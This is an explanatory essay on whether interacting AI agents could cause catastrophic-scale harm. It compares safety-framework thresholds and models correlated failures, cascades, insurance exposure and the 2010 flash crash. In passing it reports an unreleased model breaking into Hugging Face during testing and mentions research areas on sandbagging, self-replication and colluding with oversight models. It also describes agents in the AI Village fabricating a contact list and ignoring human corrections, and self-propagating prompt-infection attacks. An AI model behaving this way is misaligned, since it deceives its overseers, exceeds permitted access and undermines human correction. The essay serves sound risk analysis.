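# Can interacting AI agents cause harm as severe as the catastrophes that safety frameworks target?

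## What safety frameworks count as catastrophic, and why agent interactions are left out

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks. In these documents, they name the severe risks they track, explain how they test their models for those risks, and say what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. GovAI also says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act build partly on these frameworks.

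These documents mostly cover a model's abilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. But companies now deploy many models as AI agents, which use tools to take actions over several steps with limited human direction. Agents trade with other agents, pass work to them and compete with them for the same resources. These interactions could cause harm even if each agent looks harmless when tested alone. The frameworks barely cover this kind of harm. Whether that is reasonable depends on how severe the harm could be, judged against what developers and legislators mean by "catastrophic".

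### The severity bars

A severity bar is the amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, above which an outcome counts as severe or catastrophic under a framework or law. OpenAI uses two severity bars.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, version 2) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices meet new legal duties in California and the European Union, uses a much lower threshold. That document counts as catastrophic the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI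 acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

The lower figures come from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A committee analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly puts the line at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at property damage and losses above $1 billion, again from a single incident. Injuries count here, whereas OpenAI's version of the figure mentions only fatalities. An accident that killed ten people and badly hurt sixty would clear California's bar and miss OpenAI's number. (OpenAI introduces its number with the word "including", so it is probably best read as an example of severe harm and not as a floor.)

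Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, defines catastrophic risk without a number. It gives the term its "plain meaning", the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, and lists existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. One threshold in the policy suggests the scale Anthropic has in mind, as it covers new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic handles statutory figures in separate compliance documents. In its June proposal for regulation, Anthropic (2026) recommends that lawmakers use a definition that matches the one in SB 53.

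| Source | Harm to people | Economic harm | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No such condition |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No figure; existential threats are an example | No figure; destabilised global systems are an example | No such condition |
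| SB 53, in the analysis by the California State Assembly | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

OpenAI's thresholds are much higher than California's. If "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's damage threshold is 200 times California's $1 billion. If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, its death threshold is 40 times California's 50. The crash of one full airliner would exceed California's death threshold several times over, but it would take many such crashes to reach OpenAI's.

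So whether interacting agents could cause a catastrophe depends on the threshold. Suppose a few thousand purchasing agents, all reacting to one another's orders, disrupted a supply chain and cost businesses $5 billion in a week. That loss is five times the threshold in SB 53 and at most a fortieth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. The claim that agent interactions can't be catastrophic may well be right under one threshold and wrong under the other, and people arguing about this often don't say which threshold they mean.

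### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the capability creates a risk that meets all five of the following criteria, so severe harm alone is not enough. OpenAI based the criteria partly on an earlier framework from Meta.

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and frontier AI enables that pathway.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for the harm.
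3. Severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who or what would do the damage and by which steps, ends in harm above the bar.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors by using existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as its example) without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms become inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy them.

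Harm meets the last criterion if it is either sudden or irreversible, so the criterion excludes only harm that is both gradual and reversible. A severe market crash would meet it even if the market recovered within a month, and so would the slow loss of a human ability that no one could restore.

The plausibility criterion requires only a pathway that someone can trace, with no minimum probability. The net new criterion is harder for interaction risks to meet, because markets crashed and power grids failed long before 2021.

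Three capabilities meet the criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. For the first, the upper end of what OpenAI has in mind is a pathogen that could cause millions of deaths. Self-improvement differs from the other two because it kills nobody directly. OpenAI's concern is that AI systems might speed up AI research so much that new dangers would appear faster than its oversight could find them. It describes the consequences as "hard-to-predict", so at least one risk meets the criteria even though OpenAI cannot specify its final harm.

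OpenAI has a second tier below the tracked capabilities, which it calls Research Categories. These areas could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't meet every criterion for tracking, often because the threat model is immature or because nobody can yet measure the capability rigorously. The five categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these areas, work on measurement, and share its findings where feasible. The requirements for inclusion in this tier are low, which matters for the objections to including interaction risk.

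These criteria may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, saying that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the reporter Ana Maria Constantin (2026) described two events that prompted the rewrite: OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattack, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing.

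OpenAI does not seem to have published its new Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about how risky a system is. That may or may not be the same document. None of the nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November is a new Preparedness Framework. Version 2 is therefore still the one to use, although OpenAI has already called it out of date.

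### What interaction risk is

An interaction risk is a risk of harm from what several AI agents do to or with one another, which may not appear when each agent is tested alone. The fullest survey of such risks is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether they cooperate.

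Miscoordination is a failure between agents that share a goal. For example, two self-driving vehicles that meet in a narrow street may both try to avoid a crash but hit each other because one learned to swerve left and the other learned to swerve right. Neither has a bad objective, and each would have passed a driving test among vehicles that swerve the same way it does.

In conflict, the agents have different goals and fail to reach a settlement that would have left both better off. For example, two farms that draw on the same underground reservoir might each let an agent run their irrigation. Each agent pumps early because it expects the other to, and the reservoir runs dry in a season when moderate use would have kept both farms going.

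Collusion is the reverse problem, in which agents cooperate too well, at someone else's expense. The pricing agents of two neighbouring petrol stations may each learn that the other matches its price cuts, so both keep prices high and drivers pay more. This can happen even if no one told the agents to collude and they never exchanged a message.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely or worse. Two are familiar from economics, namely unequal information between agents and the inability to make promises that others will believe. Two more are network structures, through which one agent's small error can spread to many, and feedback loops that destabilise a system. The remaining three are selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour, the emergence of goals or abilities in a group that no member has, and security weaknesses that exist only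 because many agents are connected.

According to the survey, most of the possible dynamics it describes had not yet emerged. This was written in early 2025, and such statements go out of date quickly, but it is a fair starting point for any defence of the omission.

### How the omission comes about

Safety frameworks probably leave out agent interactions largely because they assess models individually. OpenAI, for example, tracks the capabilities of each model. Two trading agents that overreact to each other's orders may both lack dangerous capabilities, so neither would cross a capability threshold. Developers also test each model before release, when they cannot know which other companies' agents it will meet.

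OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, has almost the same list, but it adds AI sabotage and omits manipulation. The thresholds in Anthropic's own policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of these lists has a category for what agents do to one another.

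The frameworks do touch on interaction, though only marginally. In its research category on undermining safeguards, OpenAI mentions a model "colluding with oversight models", which is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, with the developer as the victim. Anthropic's phrase about the destabilisation of global systems is broad enough to cover a financial collapse or grid failure that began among agents, although neither would trigger a threshold in its policy. Anthropic also argues that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers at once, and that one company pausing alone might make things worse, but this argument concerns interaction between companies, not agents.

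Practice may be changing faster than the frameworks. In its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reports that it continuously has teams of its strongest models attack its own training environment. The models try, among other things, to communicate with agents that OpenAI means to isolate them from. This tests containment and involves only agents inside one company, but it treats contact between agents as a hazard in its own right.

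### Three objections to including interaction risk

No developer appears to have argued in print that interaction risks do not belong in a safety framework, so developers' reasons for leaving them out have to be inferred. The best evidence is OpenAI's criteria and its stated reasons for removing a different risk, persuasion, from its framework.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a persuasion category, which covered AI systems that could change people's beliefs and actions on a large scale. Version 2 removed it. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from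 society as a whole, but argues that OpenAI must still do its part. He also put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's models, whose reply called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended that persuasion return at least as a research category.

OpenAI returned to manipulation a year later in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy legal requirements. There it calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing a model before release. A similar argument could be made for leaving out agent interactions.

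Leaving agent interactions out is also easier to defend than including them, because a risk must meet all five criteria. A defender only has to show that each route to harm fails one criterion, and the criterion can differ between routes.

#### The harm is diffuse

On this view, interactions between agents do a little damage to each of many people. Pricing agents that collude cost each customer a little, and agents that misunderstand one another produce wrong orders and missed payments. The total could be large, but no single event would resemble an epidemic or an attack on a power station. There is also no obvious place to intervene. Safety frameworks rely on measures such as holding back a model, restricting who may use it and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which work when the harm has to pass through one model. Competition authorities, financial regulators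 and the companies using the agents are better placed to act when the harm comes from a thousand ordinary deployments by hundreds of firms. A developer that added such problems to its framework would take attention away from weapons. Anthropic gives a general reason of this kind for keeping its policy narrow, saying that it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

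Nobody at a developer has published this argument about agents. OpenAI's remarks on manipulation come closest, and OpenAI and Anthropic both make the point about attention in general terms. It seems to me a strong argument about who should act, but it is weaker on the size of the harm. OpenAI's higher bar counts economic damage without requiring that it happen on a single day, so small, widely spread losses could in principle add up to a severe total, though they would also have to be irremediable to meet the final criterion. The argument also assumes that losses stay small and widely spread, which is an empirical question.

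#### The harm is recoverable

One argument for leaving out agent interactions is that the damage they cause is easier to reverse. A released pathogen cannot be recalled, and neither can stolen model weights. But exchanges can halt trading, banks can reverse payments, grid operators can restart a grid section by section, and whoever runs an agent can usually switch it off. Societies also have long experience with crashes and blackouts, and have built institutions to deal with them. Much of the damage is temporary too. If a share price falls by a tenth and recovers the same afternoon, shareholders who did not trade have lost nothing. On this argument, a framework for the worst outcomes should give its limited space to irreversible ones.

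This argument is also a reconstruction, and it depends on the word "irremediable". The criterion is "instantaneous or irremediable", so recoverability alone does not exclude sudden harm. Anyone defending the argument must also show that recovery is quick and complete enough to keep the actual loss below the severity threshold. That is often a fair claim about share prices, but much less so about a long winter power cut, because restoring power does not help those who have already died. The argument also assumes that repairers still have working tools and communications, which a large enough failure might disable.

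#### The harm is speculative

A defender of leaving agent interactions out can quote the opposing side, since Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of the dynamics they describe had not emerged. Much of what researchers know comes from simulations and small experiments, and several more steps, each uncertain, would have to follow before these dynamics caused thousands of deaths. Interaction risks are also hard to measure. They depend on which agents meet, in what numbers and under what rules, so a developer that tests its own model before release cannot reproduce those conditions. A threshold that no one can measure would be an empty promise, and a framework with many of them would be less credible on the risks it can measure.

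Hammond and colleagues provide the premise but don't draw this conclusion, and they offer their survey as a guide to problems worth working on early. The conclusion is my reconstruction from OpenAI's criteria that a risk be plausible and measurable. The point about measurement seems to me the best single reason why the frameworks don't currently address agent interactions, and it would justify keeping them out of the tracked tier for now.

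It does not explain why interaction is also missing from the research tier, which OpenAI created for areas where threat models and measurements are immature. In a footnote on threat models, OpenAI accepts that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never occurred. Anthropic keeps thresholds in its policy while admitting that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. So neither company treats the lack of a precedent or a finished test as enough reason to ignore a risk.

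## How many small agent failures become one large loss

Small agent failures can add up to one large loss when many agents fail for the same reason, or when one agent's failure causes the next. When failures are largely independent, as most everyday software faults and clerical mistakes are, the total loss is predictable and companies can budget for it. The objection that agents do only diffuse harm is therefore often right.

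### Separate causes and shared causes

Suppose organisations run 10,000 agent deployments, each consisting of one agent or a small team of agents doing a job. Each deployment has a 0.001 probability of failing each day, and each failure costs $1 million. (These figures are invented for illustration.) The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3, and roughly three days in four have 7 to 13 failures. The chance of 100 or more in one day is below one in 10⁶⁰.

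The losses still add up to about $3.7 billion a year. But SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to single incidents, and no single day's losses come close to it.

Suppose instead that the deployments fail only when something they share goes wrong, such as a faulty update to a model that many of them use. This happens with probability 0.002 a day and causes half of them to fail. The mean is still 0.002 × 5,000 = 10 failures a day. But on 499 days out of 500 nothing happens, and on the remaining day 5,000 deployments fail together, causing a loss of $5 billion. The chance of at least one such day in a year is slightly over half.

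That loss is well above SB 53's threshold but far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At $1 million per failure, reaching even the low end of OpenAI's threshold, $200 billion, would take 200,000 simultaneous failures, or 400,000 deployments if the shared cause takes down half of them. With only 10,000 deployments, half of them failing, each failure would have to lose $40 million. So in this example a shared cause is enough to pass the lower threshold, but passing the higher one also takes many more agents or much more money under each agent's control.

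A developer that tests its model alone would measure the same failure rate in both cases, because each deployment fails on one day in a thousand. The cases differ only in how often deployments fail on the same day. If one deployment is down, the probability that any other is also down is one half in the shared-cause case and 0.001 in the independent case.

Even a weak correlation between failures can matter. If each of N deployments fails with probability p on a given day, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the number of failures per day is Np(1−p) × [1 + (N−1)ρ]. With 10,000 deployments, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times larger, about 32 failures instead of 3, because the correlation applies to almost 50 million pairs. In the shared-cause case, ρ is about 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 223.

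### How alike the errors of different models are

The most obvious shared cause is the model itself. Companies start many agents from one specification, so a single flaw can sit in every copy, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government. The institute's earlier *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) noted that a government that standardises on one model exposes every department to any flaw in it. Standardising may still look prudent, since there is only one system to test and control.

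Using models from several companies makes shared errors less likely, though by less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

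The same study simulated hiring with real résumés, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from the study's set, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because competent recruiters would also agree on who fits a job badly. Even so, the twenty firms left about as many people without an interview as five or six firms ranking at random would have.

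A group of models is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters typically have 0.1 to 0.3. The correlation barely changed without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would cut the typical error by about 8%, compared with about 32% for three equally accurate people whose errors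 correlate at 0.2.

How the models differ also matters. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in pairs on ten benchmarks. They scored how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured how different the models were by compressing their raw text together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086, which is 48% lower but still above chance. When they instead sorted the pairs by how much their answers differed in meaning, the score hardly changed (0.141 against 0.139). A company that picks a second supplier because its model's answers differ in content may therefore gain very little protection.

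None of these numbers can serve as ρ in the example. The tests gave every model the same question, but real deployments mostly handle different inputs. The tests also measured whether models gave the same wrong answer, not whether they failed on the same day. Still, the results suggest that using several suppliers won't make failures independent when thousands of agents read the same input, such as a misleading news story or a malicious document.

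### Failures that cause other failures

Unlike a shared cause, a cascade requires contact between agents. For example, one agent passes a wrong figure to another, which acts on it and passes on the result.

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure then leads to R others on average, those lead to R², and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total is

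1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

This gives 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Mathematicians call this kind of cascade a branching process, and epidemiologists use R for infections. If each of the ten independent failures a day in the first example set off a cascade with R = 0.99, the average loss would be about $1 billion a day.

R depends on how many others each deployment feeds and how often they accept a bad input, so a small increase in connections can create a substantial chance of losing billions. Suppose each deployment sends its output to three others, and each recipient accepts a wrong output with probability 0.3. Then R is 0.9, and the expected loss per initial failure is $10 million. With a fourth recipient, R is 1.2 and the formula no longer applies, because each round of failures is on average larger than the last. If the number of further failures that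 each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 69% of initial failures still die out by chance. The other 31% each spread to about 31% of the system, or 3,100 deployments, and cause $3.1 billion in losses.

The average cascade size is a poor guide to individual cascades when R is near 1. At R = 0.99 the mean cascade has 100 failures, but 37% of initial failures cause no further failures and the standard deviation is close to 1,000. At exactly R = 1 the chance that a cascade reaches at least n failures is roughly 0.8/√n. That is 8% for 100 failures and 0.8% for 10,000, so a cascade a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

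When each failure causes one more on average (R = 1), the number of failures per round changes at random until a round happens to contain none, which ends the cascade. Most cascades end almost at once because they start with a single failure. A few grow by chance early on, and a cascade with 50 failures in its current round will usually last for many more rounds. When R is below 1, the number of failures tends to shrink each round, so the probability of a larger cascade falls sharply beyond about 2/(1 − R)² total failures, which is 200 at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. A short record of small cascades is therefore weak evidence of safety.

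Network size is one limit on how far a cascade can go. If all 10,000 deployments in a system failed, at a loss of $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, well short of $200 billion. The cascade would also slow before reaching all of them, because a growing share of the deployments that each failure could spread to would already have failed.

Differences between systems lower R. If only a third of recipients are vulnerable to a particular error, an R of 1.2 drops to 0.4 and the expected total is under two failures. Sharing a model reduces this benefit, since an agent with the sender's blind spot is less likely to catch the mistake.

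Limits on what each agent may do reduce the cost of every failure. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $20,000. If every deployment in the shared-cause example had that limit and could do no other damage, 5,000 simultaneous failures would cost at most $100 million, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

R can also change over time. If R were always above 1, the network would run into trouble within days, and its operators would presumably fix it. A network is more worrying if its R stays below 1 on ordinary days but rises above 1 under stress, for example when agents act faster than human reviewers can check their actions.

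### What tests of agent teams have found

The two Gradient Institute studies describe how these failures arise in systems of language-model agents. The first six failure modes in the table come from the 2025 study and occur within a single organisation. The last two come from the 2026 study, which also covers agents that belong to different organisations.

| Failure mode | What happens | Effect on the size of a loss |
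|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent accepts another's wrong output and builds on it | Spreads failures |
| Communication failure | Agents read a message differently, or omit what the other needs | Starts failures and helps them spread |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models fail on the same inputs | Acts as a shared cause |
| Conformity bias | Agents move towards the view of the majority, right or wrong | Spreads failures |
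| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | Starts failures |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue separate targets and hurt the organisation | Starts failures |
| Cascading infection | Malicious text makes each agent that reads it pass it on | Spreads failures |
| Destabilising dynamics | Many agents react alike to a signal, and their reactions change it | Acts as a shared cause and spreads failures |

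Many of the studies' examples are hypothetical. In one, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the agents for purchasing, production and shipping each commit money based on the wrong figure. Reid and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies have reasons not to report them.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked which agents repeated it or relied on it. The two main quantities in their model are β, the chance in each round that an agent holding the claim passes it to an agent that reads its output, and δ, the chance in each round that an agent drops the claim. The claim spreads at first if βρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A) measures how densely the team is connected (if every agent reads k others, it equals k). An agent holds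 the claim for about 1/δ rounds and convinces about βρ(A) others in each, so βρ(A)/δ is this network's version of the reproduction number R.

The fitted β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on how the team was connected. The fitted δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had it. Even in the team with the lowest β, R is about 15 for each agent that reads the sender's output. By the end of the runs, 82% to 100% of agents held the claim.

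That is far above 1, but these teams worked on a common task and read one another's output round after round. In terms of the earlier example, each team is closer to one deployment than to the whole population of 10,000. The experiment makes it plausible that a single error can take down a team, but it doesn't show how easily the error would spread to another company's team. The spread was also fairly easy to stop. A filter that traced claims back through the messages and intervened when necessary prevented the final infection in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents talked to each other.

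Agents can weaken errors as well as amplify them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) defines an amplification factor for chains of agents that is below 1 when the chain weakens an error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, also allow for agents that correct what they receive. They ran the same task with and without an injected error and measured how much of the error entered and left each agent. In some runs they gave the error to every agent that read the shared input, which roughly corresponds to a shared cause. In others they gave it to only one, which is closer to a cascade.

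The researchers used these local measurements to predict how strongly a whole team would respond. Across three base models and six ways of organising a team, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a simpler regression. So tests of individual agents can sometimes predict interaction risk. But the tasks were question answering, and the researchers knew how the agents in each team were connected, which a developer testing a model before release does not know.

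Yu and colleagues also used their method to find the agent where extra evidence would help most. Giving that agent retrieved documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Retrieval would probably have helped elsewhere in the team too, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

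At least one well-described case happened outside a controlled experiment. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 made up a 93-person contact list. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The mix of models did not stop the false belief from spreading, and the failed corrections fit the near-zero values of δ in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The damage was small, a little over eight hours of each agent's time.

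Malicious instructions can travel in a similar way. Reid and colleagues describe work by Lee and Tiwari (2024) on "prompt infection", in which text tells the agent that reads it to pass the same text on to others. They also cite a count of 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, 60 of them from one account. The count does not include how many agents obeyed, which is needed to estimate R. One defence that Reid and colleagues list is to have an agent with no permission to act paraphrase outside text before any other agent reads it. Rewording can break the instruction, and the agent that reads the original text can't act on it.

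R between organisations is probably low for now because they have few connections. The 2026 Gradient study, which drew on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found that companies rarely built systems of deliberately connected agents. Many customer-facing systems had only one agent active at a time. These findings support the diffuse-harm objection as a description of mid-2026, although a handful of conversations is thin evidence and customers' own agents have already started using companies' services.

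### What insurers have done about correlated losses

Insurance relies on independent losses, so it matters to insurers which of the two cases is closer to the truth. If failures were independent, an insurer covering all 10,000 deployments could set aside $25 million for each day's claims and fall short less than once in 50,000 days. If failures shared a cause, it would need $5 billion, even though average claims would be the same.

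Many in the insurance industry worry that AI failures could cause many losses at once. Older policies often neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, a gap that insurers call "silent AI". Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports the view of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that dependence on a few model providers makes this exposure more likely to be systemic, much as dependence on a few cloud companies does. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the firm's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries. The insurer Chubb tells its customers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic".

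Insurers have responded mainly by narrowing their coverage. The law firm Fenwick describes new AI exclusions and revised policy forms ahead of 2026 renewals. According to the news aggregator AllMind, Great American, Chubb and W. R. Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to exclude a broad range of AI liabilities. According to the same item, the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure of AI agents.

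Insurers have not completely withdrawn from covering AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a mix of explicit cover, exclusions and threats the wording does not address. Munich Re and Greenlight Re now insure losses from errors by AI screening tools, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*.

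The largest figure comes from AIUC, a company that insures AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports AIUC's scenario of a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses. That is a hundred times SB 53's threshold and half of $200 billion. If each failure caused $1 million in losses, reaching that total would take 100,000 failures at once. The article presents the figure as a scenario, not a forecast. AIUC also estimates trillions in wider costs, but that assumes insurers withdraw cover and businesses then use less AI.

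Other cyber specialists consider widespread catastrophic losses directly linked to AI unlikely in the near term, according to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*. Two experts in Insurance Business' *How AI-fueled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering* expect AI to speed up a systemic loss rather than trigger one by itself. They put more weight on how diversified and resilient the affected organisations are.

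The exclusions are better evidence that insurers cannot price correlated losses than that such losses are likely, because an insurer has reason to exclude anything for which it lacks a record of claims. The cases in the trade press are also individual rather than correlated, such as a solar company's lawsuit against Google for at least $110 million over false statements in Google's AI search summaries. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the basic obstacle to pricing is a lack of data on how often losses occur and how large they are. CSIS also recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that set up layered cover for nuclear accidents.

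## Market crashes caused by interacting trading agents

Insurers have almost no claims data on correlated AI failures, but financial markets have decades of data on automated systems that react to one another. Most of these trading systems follow fixed rules, whereas AI agents choose their own steps. Trading systems are still the closest precedent, because exchanges log every trade and regulators have reconstructed the worst days almost second by second.

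### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a rapid fall in market prices, driven largely by automated trading, that reverses within minutes or hours. The best-documented one happened in US markets on 6 May 2010. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

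Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. Much of the crash took place in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shareholdings. It had set its selling program to trade at 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas in an earlier sale of that size the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000.

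High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were probably the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. In those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly without changing what they held. Trading volume rose, so the selling program sped up, and the price fell by 3%.

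Too few long-term investors were buying, so the fast traders began passing the same contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program's rule set its sales at 9% of trading volume, regardless of whether the trades reflected real demand. These trades therefore called for about 2,400 further sales, although the fast traders had absorbed only about 200 contracts. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and waiting buy orders dropped to less than 1% of their morning level.

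At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers who had been missing came back, and the price steadied and then rose. The mutual fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts during this recovery, so the size of its order can't explain the crash by itself.

Trading in shares also broke down at about the same time. Many firms' trading programs switched off automatically after a sharp price move, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some suspected bad data, others feared a disaster they had not yet heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely. Orders to sell at any price then met placeholder bids that nobody had expected to be used. Some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. Major indexes, already more than 4% below the previous day's close, had lost a further 5–6%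 within minutes. Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 3:00 p.m., and the indexes closed about 3% down.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses account-level data to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. The 16 high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower market makers (traders who routinely both buy and sell) never held more than 1,500. Combined, the two groups stayed under 6,000, less than a twelfth of the 75,000 on sale. The high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change significantly while prices fell, but the market makers' pattern did.

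This matters for testing because someone examining the fastest programs on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour that contributed to the crash on 6 May, when the market around them had changed. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

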